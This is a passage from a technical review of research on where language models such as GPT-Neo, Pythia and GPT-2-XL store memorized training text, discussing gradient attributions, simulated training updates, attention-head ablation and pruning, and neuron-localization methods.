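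These results make the recognition explanation reasonable, but nobody has tested it on the GPT-Neo gradients. A good first test would be to split the gradient by position. If recognition is responsible, the lower layers' extra share of the gradient should come largely from distinctive words in the prefix.

### Splitting a training update into three factors

The evidence so far concerns finished models. Eichin and colleagues add evidence from during training by simulating updates for Pythia. Their method extends the one in *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025), which traces a model's behaviour to its weights, training examples and training steps.

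Pythia's optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. It also uses momentum, a running average of earlier gradients, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. One training step subtracts a vector u from the weights. Let Φ(x) be the gradient of the loss on sequence x, averaged along the straight path from the old weights to the new ones. The loss on x changes by exactly −Φ(x) · u, because the average slope along a path times the distance gives the total change.

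The vector u is a sum of parts: one for each training sequence in the batch, one for momentum and one for weight decay. Each part r changes the loss on x by

I(r, x) = −‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u(r)‖ · cos(Φ(x), u(r)).

The first factor is how sensitive the loss on x is to changes in the weights. The second is the size of that part of the update. The cosine measures alignment and ranges from 1, when the part moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on x fastest, to −1, when it moves them in the direction that raises it fastest. When I is negative, the loss falls.

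An invented model with one lower and one upper weight shows how this works. Let Φ be (4, 3), so the sensitivity is 5.

| Source of the update | Amount subtracted (lower, upper) | Size | Alignment | Loss change via lower weight | Loss change via upper weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage itself | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Other training text | (−0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0 | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
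| Weight decay | (−0.01, 0) | 0.01 | −0.8 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |

The other training text has no overall effect on the passage because the damage it does through the lower weight cancels the benefit it brings through the upper one. Splitting the calculation by layer shows both effects. Training on the passage changed only the lower weight, although the upper weight also has a large gradient.

Eichin and colleagues checked the accounting on several models in the ExPLAIND study. Using 100 points along each path, they reproduced every classification made by two image classifiers and a small transformer trained on arithmetic. For EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, they reproduced loss changes averaging 6 × 10⁻⁴ with an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The method can therefore divide up a given update very accurately, but Eichin and colleagues say it is not designed to give causal explanations.

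### Learning in Pythia's lower layers

Of the six Pythia models in the memorization study, Eichin and colleagues examined the one with 1 billion parameters most closely. They applied the method to the four groups of 32 sequences described earlier, splitting each sequence into a 32-token prefix and a 32-token continuation.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, losses diverged from those of the controls by about step 256 for recited text and about step 1,000 for recollected text, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model could predict more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences, almost twice the share for the controls.

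They then measured self-alignment, the alignment between a sequence's gradient and the update that sequence causes. For most of training, self-alignment was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, 0.25 for recollected text and 0.18 for both control groups. Recited text, which had the highest sensitivity, caused the smallest updates.

AdamW's rescaling can make the sequences with the largest gradients cause the smallest updates. Suppose one sequence has a gradient of 3 on a weight whose recent gradients have been around 10, and another has a gradient of 2 on a weight whose recent gradients have been around 1. Dividing each gradient by the size of the weight's recent gradients gives updates in the ratio 0.3 to 2. The gradients of recited text probably fall more on weights that usually receive large gradients.

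In the 1-billion-parameter model, self-alignment was highest in the lower layers, where memorized text was also most sensitive. Of the model's components, MLP layers contributed most to the self-alignment of recited text. For recollected text, the input embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) contributed about as much as the MLP layers. In the controls, the MLP contribution was roughly half as large, and the embeddings contributed most. The query, key and value matrices of the attention layers also contributed much more for memorized text than for the controls. Eichin and colleagues describe the learning as spread across the model, with distinct peaks.

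The peaks in sensitivity and self-alignment are less independent than they look. With plain gradient descent, the update from a sequence would point along the sequence's own gradient, and self-alignment would be 1 if the step barely changed that gradient. AdamW can lower it by scaling each weight's update differently. For example, if two weights have typical gradients of 1 and 0.1, a gradient of (1, 1) produces an update proportional to (1, 10) and an alignment of 0.77, while a gradient of (1, 0) gives an alignment of 1. Each layer's contribution to self-alignment is roughly a weighted sum of its squared gradients, so layers with high sensitivity will tend to contribute more.

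Self-alignment therefore partly measures how a sequence's gradient is distributed over the weights. Higher values for memorized text could mean that its gradient is concentrated on fewer weights, which would fit with localized memory, but they do not directly show that the model learned more from those sequences. The comparison with the controls is more informative because all four groups went through the same optimizer.

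The ExPLAIND study analysed EuroLLM on ordinary multilingual text. At first, most of the improvement in the model's predictions came through MLP layers, increasingly those near the output. After about step 60,000, intermediate and lower layers became relatively more important, as did attention. The layers that matter for learning can therefore shift during training even when the text wasn't selected for memorization. In Pythia, the lower layers' prominence on memorized text was more constant.

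### Why recited text needs repetition

A model trains on many other texts between two copies of the same passage, and each update can undo part of what it learned from that passage. To measure this, Eichin and colleagues calculated how well updates from other training data aligned with the gradients on the sequences they studied. For recited text, the alignment was positive until step 128, turned negative by step 256 and kept falling until the end of training. For recollected text and the controls, it stayed near zero most of the time.

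The damage to recited text was concentrated in layers 0 to 3, especially late in training. Weight decay weakened recited text in these layers throughout training, while its effect on recollected text faded in the second half. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other data and weight decay keep weakening recited text in the lower layers, so the model needs to see more copies to restore it. Recollected text seems to rely on directions in the weights that other updates mostly don't change, so a few copies are enough.

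To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose each copy of a passage lowers its loss by 0.2, and each training step without a copy raises it by 0.001. A copy would have to appear about once every 200 steps to offset the increase, or 500 times in 100,000 steps. If the erosion were 100 times weaker, five copies would be enough.

This account would explain why duplication matters much more for some passages than for others. It also fits the results across model sizes. The erosion was weaker in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly helped memorized text on average. Eichin and colleagues see this as a reason larger models forget less.

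Low loss alone does not explain why recited text erodes. A text with a very low loss has little room to improve, so almost any change will make it worse, but recollected text also has a low loss and showed little erosion. Duplication alone cannot explain the effect either, because the controls with many copies did not show it. Nobody has trained the same model without weight decay, or varied the spacing between copies, to see whether recited text then survives with fewer repetitions.

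### How closely the simulated updates match real training

Pythia's developers released checkpoints but not the optimizer state, so Eichin and colleagues could not replay the original training steps. Instead, at 33 checkpoints, they added their sequences to a batch of 1,024 others from the end of the training data and simulated one update. They estimated the scaling of each weight from another 256 sequences. They calculated that this should introduce an error of about 4% in the updates, or less than 10% if the gradients vary more than expected.

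Leaving out momentum is a bigger departure. With Pythia's settings, the current batch normally supplies only a tenth of the weighted average that drives an update, and earlier batches supply the rest. A passage's gradient also keeps affecting updates for several steps after the passage appears. The omission may not matter much if gradients on other data point in similar directions from one batch to the next, but in EuroLLM the effect of momentum on the loss switched sign from step to step. The omission is more likely to distort the estimates of erosion than those of self-alignment, because most of the missing momentum would have come from other training data.

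The samples are also small. Eichin and colleagues tested whether their measurements could predict which of 128 sequences the 1-billion-parameter model would memorize. At step 10,000, the loss alone predicted this with 84.4% accuracy. Adding the new measurements raised accuracy to 90.6%, a gain of about eight sequences. Self-alignment added little once the predictor had the loss, which suggests that it largely reflects how predictable a sequence already is. Across model sizes, Eichin and colleagues also failed to reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences that an earlier dataset lists as memorized, which they attribute to small numerical differences in hardware and software.

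### What a gradient at the end of training can show

Each time a model trains on a passage, it changes weights in every layer that receives an error. According to Katz and colleagues, the update to an MLP layer adds or subtracts copies of the incoming vectors in the first matrix, and shifts the second matrix so that its output moves towards the correct token. The final weights combine many such changes with those from all other text.

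A gradient at the end of training does not record those changes. It can even be largest on a weight that learning never changed, as in the earlier "unsubscribe" example.

In Pythia, sensitivity was highest in the lower layers while the model was still learning the sequences. This makes it more credible that the lower-layer pattern reflects where learning took place, but the evidence comes from simulated updates and applies only to Pythia. GPT-Neo's final gradients cannot establish where learning took place in that model, though they can help researchers choose which weights to test by intervention.

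The account of forgetting suggests another possible explanation for the GPT-Neo pattern. If training on other data keeps damaging recited text in the lower layers, the gradient there may partly reflect damage done since the model last trained on a copy of the passage. A large lower-layer share would then show where the passage has been damaged, even if the upper layers store just as much of it in a more stable form. This is speculative, but it could be tested because the GPT-Neo sample lists how often each paragraph occurs in the training data. If the explanation is right, paragraphs with many copies should have a larger lower-layer share than equally predictable paragraphs with few.

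## Do particular attention heads carry memorized text?

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stands out from the other 599 matrices in the gradient map of memorized text in GPT-Neo 125M. This matrix determines what the head copies from earlier tokens. Stoehr and colleagues call this head the "memorization head". The matrix also ranks first in the contrastive map, but that probably adds no independent support, for the reasons given earlier.

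They then looked at how the head handles single tokens by computing gradients with respect to activations instead of weights. Activations are the vectors the model produces while reading a text. At each position they took the largest absolute gradient in a head's value vector. On the newsletter passage, head 2 had large gradients at "Washington" and "Subscribe", while most other heads in the layer had them at neighbouring tokens such as "of" and the full stop.

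When GPT-Neo produced the first token of the continuation, head 2 attended to "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers", while heads 3 to 11 attended more to punctuation and common function words. Replacing "email" also disrupts the recitation more than replacing any other word. The heads in layer 2 behaved quite differently.

The two observations overlap more than they seem to. If v(j) is a head's value vector at position j and δ(i) is the error that reaches the head's output at position i, the gradient on v(j) is

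∂L/∂v(j) = Σ αᵢⱼ · W_Oᵀ · δ(i).

Each term contains αᵢⱼ, the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. A token that receives almost no attention therefore has almost no gradient, and a head that attends mainly to "Washington" will tend to have its largest gradient there, regardless of the head's function.

Focused attention may also raise the score of the value matrix. For a single prediction, the gradient on that matrix is proportional to the attention-weighted average of the vectors the head attends to. The average of 50 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.14, while a single one has a length of 1. Real token vectors are related to each other, so the difference would be smaller in GPT-Neo. But a head could still score highly because it focuses on a few tokens, even if it does so on every text, memorized or not.

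### The rare-token test

To test whether head 2 in layer 1 attends more to rare tokens in general, Stoehr and colleagues counted how often each of the 34,562 distinct tokens occurs in their corpus. They used these counts to rank the 50 prefix tokens of every paragraph from 0 (rarest) to 49 (most frequent), allowing ties. They then ran each paragraph through GPT-Neo, recorded how much each head attended to each prefix token when the model produced the first token of the continuation, and summed each head's attention by rank. For head 2, attention falls almost linearly as frequency rises, with a correlation of −0.97, the strongest they found.

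The correlation describes totals over thousands of paragraphs, so it can be close to −1 even if the preference is weak and varies widely between paragraphs. For example, a head might give the rarest token 3% of its attention on average and the most frequent token 1%, with a spread of 3 percentage points from one paragraph to the next. The correlation between attention and rank would then be about −0.2 within a single paragraph, but stronger than −0.99 in the totals over 10,000 paragraphs.

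Ties probably exaggerate the slope as well. Common tokens such as commas repeat within a paragraph and share a rank, which often leaves the highest ranks empty. This lowers every head's totals at the frequent end, so the contrast between head 2 and its neighbours is more informative than the −0.97.

A bigger limitation is that the test covered every paragraph in the corpus, and GPT-Neo recites only about 3% of them in full. The result therefore mostly describes how the head treats text that the model does not recite. Rare words reveal a lot about a text's subject, so a head that attends to them would be useful for predicting almost any text. The test does not tie the head's preference for rare words to memorization, because it shows neither that the preference is stronger on memorized paragraphs nor that recitation depends on it more than ordinary prediction does.

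Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might compute a signature of each paragraph as a "bag of its rare words" and use it to look up the paragraph in memory. They did not test this idea, but it makes some sense. If three words each occur in one document in a thousand, independently of one another, all three occur together in one in a billion. Related words such as "Washington" and "D.C." appear together far more often than they would if they were independent, but a few rare words could still identify a passage.

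If they are right, head 2 helps the model find a memorized passage that is stored elsewhere. One could test this by taking the head's output on one memorized passage and inserting it while the model processes another. If the output identifies the first passage, the model should sometimes switch to reproducing that passage.

### Where patching pointed

Stoehr and colleagues did try a different kind of transplant, using two versions of each of 50 memorized paragraphs. The second version replaced the prefix token whose change most disrupts the continuation. They ran both versions, copied activations at that position from each run into the other, and measured the effect on the loss at the first token where the continuations diverge.

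Stoehr and colleagues write that patching identified components other than head 2, though they say in their discussion of limitations that their methods agree on similar components. Patching should have singled out head 2 if it were the main route by which the prefix controls the recitation. When they computed activation gradients at the same two tokens, the large values were in the keys and queries of layer 2. They do not report switching head 2 off, so their case for it rests on gradients and attention patterns.

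### Switching off single heads in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues switched off attention heads in Pythia to look for a mechanism shared by many memorized texts. Their earlier observations suggested one: updates from one recited sequence tended to help with others, and until about step 20,000 this effect came largely from attention in the lower layers. They took the three attention layers where the effect was strongest and set each head's weights to zero, one head at a time.

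In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing a single attention head usually made little difference. But with head 0 in layer 0 zeroed, the model could reproduce only 5 of the 32 recited sequences and 1 of the 32 recollected ones. Because 10 to 20% of the 64 sampled sequences were not extractable to begin with, the total fell from between 51 and 58 to 6, or by about 90%.

The loss on the control sequences rose by about 0.25, so perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rose by about 28%. This is a noticeable drop in quality, although Eichin and colleagues conclude that large parts of the model remain intact.

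General damage of this kind could stop a lot of recitation by itself, because the model has to get all 32 tokens right. If each token still had a 93% chance of being correct, and errors were independent, the model would recite only about 10% of the sequences in full. The control loss cannot show whether this happened, because it measures average probability on less predictable text. Text that the model predicts equally well but has not memorized would again be a better control.

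The head's position in layer 0 is another reason for caution. Every later layer uses layer 0's output, so recitation may depend on this head even if it stores no particular text.

In their work on GPT-Neo, Stoehr and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, wherever in the model these were. Eichin and colleagues say their own result echoes this work, but they summarize it slightly inaccurately as removing memorization by fine-tuning a single attention head. Both groups found that attention in the lowest layers matters, but they used different methods and identified heads by different criteria. The head Stoehr and colleagues identified has a large gradient and attends to rare words, while the one Eichin and colleagues identified stops recitation when zeroed.

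Eichin and colleagues report this single-head effect for models up to 1 billion parameters, but the same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion or more. The number of heads does not explain the change, because the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models each have 384. Eichin and colleagues suspect that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies. If two heads do the same job, zeroing either one leaves recitation intact, so a search that tests one head at a time will miss both. The search also covered only three layers per model, and in larger models the shared effect peaked in higher layers.

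### Removing hundreds of heads

Removing attention heads one at a time cannot reveal a mechanism that has backups, but removing many together can disable it. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed heads that a model can do without on an ordinary language task, rather than searching for memorization heads. They then counted how many memorized sequences the model could still reproduce.

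To choose the heads, they gave each one a gate with an adjustable number α. The function σ squeezes α into the range from 0 to 1. If σ(α) is above 0.5, the gate is open and the head works normally. Otherwise the head's output is multiplied by zero. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the gates to minimize

max(0, L_gated − L_original − log r) + λ · Σ σ(α).

The first term penalizes the gated model if its loss exceeds the original model's by more than log r. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro set r to 1, so any increase in loss counts. The second term adds a small penalty for every open gate. Training therefore tends to close the gates of heads that don't help with the task, but keeps useful heads open because closing them raises the first term.

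A gate that is either open or shut has no usable gradient, so they used hard gates to compute the output and the smooth function σ to compute the gradients. They started with all gates open, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of eight sequences, and kept the set of gates with the best loss relative to the original model.

They applied the method to GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to two Pythia models. They trained the gates in the table on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the perplexities on a separate part of it. For the random rows, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results of five attempts.

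| Model | Heads removed | Heads left | WikiText perplexity | Extractable at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | none | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2-XL | by gates | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2-XL | at random | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia 2.8B | none | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia 2.8B | by gates | 628 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia 2.8B | at random | 628 | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia 6.9B | none | 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 |
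| Pythia 6.9B | by gates | 650 | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| Pythia 6.9B | at random | 650 | 17.20 | 4,751 |

When the gates removed 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, the model lost 91.5% of its extractable sequences but became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text. Random pruning reduced recitation even more, but it left the model with a perplexity of 146.82, and a model that can hardly predict ordinary text would not be expected to recite either. The Pythia models provide better evidence that recitation depends on heads that are not needed to predict Wikipedia text. In those models, the gates reduced recitation more than random pruning did at k = 32, and they did no harm on WikiText.

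In image generators, by contrast, a few heads seem to matter more than others chosen at random, according to *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026). For language models, Dentan and colleagues cite *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) for the finding that deactivating the highest attention blocks can reduce recitation while preserving performance.

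Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also trained gates on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Those gates removed 558 heads from GPT-2-XL and cut the number of extractable sequences at k = 32 to 1,133. They conclude from the difference between the two sets of removed heads that memorization is spread across the attention mechanism. That may be right, but sets of 729 and 558 heads out of 1,200 must have at least 87 in common, so the comparison does not rule out a small group of essential heads within the overlap.

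In GPT-2-XL, the share of memorized sequences that survived pruning rose from 6% at k = 16 to 9% at k = 32 and 23% at k = 50. This shows that recitation did not fail at a constant rate per token, because long continuations would then have failed more often than short ones. The longer prefix may help the model continue the text correctly, and a text that qualifies at k = 50 may also be more firmly memorized.

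Some of the counts need checking. Random pruning in GPT-2-XL gives the same averages in the WikiText and LAMBADA experiments (140, 330 and 910 sequences for the three values of k), although one experiment left 471 heads and the other 642. At least one set is probably a mistake. The unpruned Pythia models also score exactly 20,000 at all three values of k. The sequences come from the same published list that Eichin and colleagues used, so unless Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro screened the sequences first, the true starting point was lower. Neither problem is large enough to explain the main result with the gates.

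### Focused attention and confident predictions

To explain the drop, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured what the heads do on memorized and non-memorized text in GPT-2-XL and Pythia 2.8B. They call a head's attention saturated when a single token receives more than 95% of it. A saturated head passes on information almost entirely from that token, which could help the model reproduce exact wording.

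Before pruning, attention heads saturated 1.76 times as often on memorized text as on non-memorized text in GPT-2-XL, and 1.40 times as often in Pythia 2.8B. After pruning, the ratios fell to 1.32 and 1.22. The remaining heads also saturated less often than the average head had before pruning. In GPT-2-XL, the rate per head fell by 30% on memorized text and 7% on non-memorized text.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also counted how often saturated heads focused on the same token. This happened more often on memorized text than on other text, and pruning narrowed the gap. However, pruning leaves fewer saturated heads that could focus on the same token, and the researchers have not checked how much of the change this explains. Many heads in such models also focus on the first token when there is nothing to copy, which would count both as saturation and as focusing on the same token.

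The clearest difference was in the logit margin, the gap between the scores of the two most probable tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, the average margin on memorized text fell from 8.79 to 3.60. A margin of m means that the top token is eᵐ times as probable as the runner-up, so these averages correspond to odds of about 6,600 to 1 and about 37 to 1. On non-memorized text, the average margin fell only slightly, from 2.01 to 1.86. The pattern was similar in GPT-2-XL, where the average margin fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorized text and from 2.02 to 1.76 on non-memorized text.

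This suggests that pruning affects confident recitation more than ordinary prediction. But very confident predictions also have more confidence to lose, and the two kinds of text differ in predictability as well as memorization, the same problem that affects the GPT-Neo gradients. Saturation and confidence fell together, but Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call this evidence correlational and leave a comparison with equally predictable text to future work.

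### Does a better benchmark score mean an intact model?

Choosing which of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads to keep is a way of adapting the model to Wikipedia, because the gates were trained on the same kind of text as the test, although no passage appears in both. The fall in perplexity from 10.08 to 9.16 therefore doesn't prove that the 729 removed heads were useless or even harmful. GPT-2 could benefit from this adaptation because its developers left Wikipedia out of the training data. The Pythia models had seen Wikipedia in the Pile, and their perplexity improved by only 2 to 3%, compared with 9% for GPT-2-XL.

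The same heads may not be redundant on every test. Of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, the LAMBADA gates kept 642 and the WikiText gates removed 729, so the WikiText gates must have removed at least 171 heads that the LAMBADA gates kept. Some of these heads may have stayed open only because training stopped after 1,000 steps, but others may well be useful for LAMBADA. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each pruned model's score only on the test used to prune it.

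Gates trained on encyclopedia articles could also remove heads needed for matching brackets or continuing a list of links. The model would then lose memorized code along with the ability to write new code. Margins on non-memorized training text changed only slightly, which is evidence against very broad damage, but measuring perplexity on unseen code and web pages would be a more direct check.

Even if quality does hold up, pruning does not erase the text. It leaves the weights unchanged, so reopening the gates makes the model recite the text again. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also warn that other prompts or sampling methods might still extract the sequences from the pruned model.

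### Important heads in six model families

Most of these results come from one or two models. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, ranked the heads of 18 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models come from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, the code model StarCoder, and three generations of OLMo.

They ablated each head by replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, which is gentler than setting it to zero. They then let the model regenerate a memorized 32-token continuation and compared it with the original. The more tokens changed, the more important they considered the head. (Their printed formula counts the tokens that stay the same, but their examples show that a higher score means more change.) They tested every head on up to 10,000 memorized sequences (2,500 for the largest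 models) from each domain, such as legal texts or a programming language.

They then compared the top 20% of heads for different texts, measuring overlap as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two random lists would have 4% of all heads in common and 36% in at least one list, an overlap of about 11%. For two memorized sequences from the same domain, the overlap averaged between 58% and 97%, depending on the model. For sequences from different domains, it was much lower, from 14% to 52%, and was only slightly above chance in the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

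A few heads ranked in the top 20% in every domain. In OLMo3 32B, these made up 1.4% of all heads. Chen and colleagues suggest that such heads are crucial for memorization itself. But three of the 18 models had none of them, and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia had just one.

The layers that contain important heads also differ between families. In Pythia, importance declines from the lower layers to the upper ones at every model size. OLMo2 13B also has several widely shared heads in its middle and later layers. Importance profiles were similar within a family and across the OLMo generations, and StarCoder's differed most from the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to each family's architecture, data and training algorithm. The positions of important heads in GPT-Neo or Pythia are therefore a poor guide to their positions in other families, although the first layers tended to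 matter in most families.

A single head typically has a small effect. In OLMo1 1B, replacing a head in layer 0 changed about 15% of the output tokens on average, or about five of 32. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it changed about 5%, or fewer than two tokens. Either change is enough to break an exact match. The same head can therefore look decisive when researchers count extractable sequences but minor when they count tokens, which makes this study hard to compare with the Pythia ablation.

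Chen and colleagues ablated heads only while the models generated memorized text. If the same heads matter just as much for text that the models compose freely, the rankings reflect which heads the models need for legal prose or Python code in general. The strong agreement within domains and weak agreement between them would fit that explanation too. Running the same ablations on non-memorized text from each domain would show whether the heads matter specifically for memorized text.

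### How much text could attention hold?

None of these ablations shows whether attention heads store text or only pass along what other parts need to retrieve it. Mathematically, heads could do some of the storing. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, proved that a single attention layer without an MLP can memorize at least

H · (min(n, d_h) − 1) + 1

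examples, where H is the number of heads, n the number of tokens in the context and d_h the size of a head's keys and queries. An example here is a context and a query with one correct output. In their proof, each added head takes responsibility for its own small set of examples. Saturated attention lets it do so with little interference with the others, which is why Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro looked for saturation.

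The proof assumes that the token vectors in each context are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, and that any n query vectors are too. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, raised the bound to H · d_h + d for contexts of any length, where d is the dimension of the token vectors.

A layer with the dimensions of GPT-Neo 125M has 12 heads of size 64 and token vectors of size 768. With 50 tokens of context, the first bound gives 589 examples and the second 1,536. Each example covers one next token, so a 50-token continuation needs up to 50 examples, and 1,536 examples cover about 30 such continuations. These figures are minimums, and in experiments with small attention-only models, Dana and colleagues found that capacity grew faster than their bound, with the square of the head size.

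Both proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Real transformers also have MLP layers that can store associations, and Dana and colleagues note that researchers usually see attention as moving information that the MLPs retrieve.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested this division of labour. They trained small transformers, with one attention layer followed by an MLP, on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences. Random bits cannot be guessed from general knowledge, so correct predictions have to come from memory. Halfway through training they replaced all the sequences with new ones, and by the end the models had forgotten the old set.

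They then built a hybrid from the attention weights at the end of training and the MLP weights saved just before the switch. Without further training, it predicted the old sequences better than chance. The final attention weights came from a model that had forgotten those sequences, so the information must have come largely from the old MLP.

The attention layer seems to have supplied information that identified each sequence. A simple classifier could identify which of 1,000 new sequences the model was processing with more than 80% accuracy from the attention layer's output at a single position, but with less than 50% accuracy from the MLP's output. Models with their attention weights fixed at zero could not learn the sequences at all. Attention was therefore necessary for memorization even though the MLP did most of the storing, so the Pythia and GPT-2 ablations would give much the same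 results if those models worked this way.

This is close to what Stoehr and colleagues imagined for GPT-Neo, except that the heads in the small model attended to fixed positions, because random bits contain no rare words. The small model had only one layer and memorized random bits, so the result may not hold for language models, and the hybrid's recall was above chance but incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues do not report combining the old attention weights with the new MLP, which would show whether attention also stored some of the sequences.

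## Is memorized text held in identifiable neurons or weight directions?

In the small transformers that Nguyen and colleagues trained, the MLP did most of the storing, and many researchers suspect the same of full-sized language models. The usual argument goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who noticed that an MLP layer has almost the same form as a lookup table. Leaving out bias terms, the layer computes

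MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) · vᵢ,

where x is the vector at the current position, kᵢ is the i-th row of the first matrix and vᵢ the i-th row of the second. The function f is typically one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each pair of a key and a value belongs to one neuron. The key determines which inputs the neuron responds to, and the strength of the response determines how much of the value the layer adds to the residual stream. An attention head computes its keys and values afresh for each text, but these are fixed weights.

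Suppose x has two entries, 2 for "sign-up form" and 1 for "promotional offers", and the layer has three neurons. The values appear here as scores for three possible next words.

| Neuron | Key | Response to (2, 1) | "register" | "unsubscribe" | "cancel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the layer | | | 6 | 7 | 4 |

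The layer's output scores "unsubscribe" highest, although no single neuron's output does. Without neuron 1 the top word would be "cancel", and without neuron 2 it would be "register". Recall depends on both neurons, but each would also activate on many other texts.

Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and collected the 25 training prefixes that activated each sampled neuron most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for each of the 160 neurons. One neuron in the first layer responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about TV shows. In the upper layers, a neuron's value sometimes predicted the next word. The value of one neuron in layer 15 predicted "part", which was the next word in 92% of the neuron's top 50 prefixes,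 such as "owing in large". Across all neurons in a layer, the value's top word matched the next word of the strongest prefix at most about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

These patterns occur in many texts, so they are not stored passages. A typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. If MLP layers hold a memorized paragraph, they probably hold it in a combination of many neurons that other texts also activate. The key-value view, the idiom experiments and the self-alignment measurements in Pythia all make MLP layers a plausible place of storage, but the key-value view gives little reason to expect that zeroing a few neurons would remove one passage and nothing else.

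### A handful of neurons per mislabelled image

The search for such neurons started with image classifiers. Maini and colleagues tested 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training images. For each image, they zeroed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest gradient score, until the classifier no longer gave the label from training. They averaged predictions over five noisy copies of each image so that the search could not succeed because of a tiny accidental sensitivity. In convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, they counted the entire output of one filter as a neuron.

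In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday images, changing the prediction for a mislabelled image required removing 5.1 neurons on average, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images required removing fewer than ten. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled image also did less harm to predictions on the rest of the training set than removing those for a correctly labelled one. For both kinds of image, the neurons were spread across several layers in similar proportions.

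Maini and colleagues reset one layer of a trained network to its state before training, then retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave the mislabelled images their wrong training labels nearly 100% of the time, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce those labels.

The low neuron count shows how many neurons one must remove to break the memory, which can be far fewer than the number that hold it. Suppose a network has memorized the wrong label "truck" for a picture of a cat. Its general features still raise the score for "cat", so "truck" may win by only a small margin. If 20 neurons each add 1 point to "truck" and "cat" has 15.5 points, zeroing five of the 20 flips the prediction, although all 20 hold part of the memory.

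Maini and colleagues also forced memorization into chosen neurons. During training, they kept some neurons active for every image and assigned each image a few others that were active only when that image appeared. Zeroing all of these image-specific neurons after training cut accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Training can therefore be designed to confine memorization to known neurons, but this doesn't show that ordinary training does so.

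The same search procedure can be used on text, and the relevant neurons might again be scattered over many layers, but the figure of five neurons does not carry over. A wrong label is a single prediction that nothing in the image supports, while a 50-token continuation takes 50 predictions, and grammar and topic help with most of them. Even for labels, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reports that where a language model implements memorization depends on the task, based on 12 text classification tasks.

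### Writing sentences into known neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested localization methods on language models by creating cases with a known answer. Boglioni and colleagues later did much the same with invented people. Chang, Thomason and Jia used 156 definitions of things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older data. For each definition, they took a new copy of the model, randomly picked 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors in its MLP layers, and trained only those until the loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% per token. A localization method then had to find the neurons whose value vectors had changed.

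They compared five methods, each of which gives every neuron a score:

- Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and records how much the loss on the passage rises.
- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's response by the length of its value vector and averages the result over the continuation.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path on which the neurons' responses grow from zero to their actual values.
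- Slimming gives each neuron an adjustable multiplier m and minimizes the loss on the passage plus λ · Σ |m|, so that only neurons useful for recall keep a large multiplier.
- Hard Concrete works like Slimming but pushes the multipliers towards 0 or 1, because in the end each neuron will be either on or off.

The last two come from network pruning. They resemble the gates that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained on attention heads, except that here the goal is to preserve one memorized passage.

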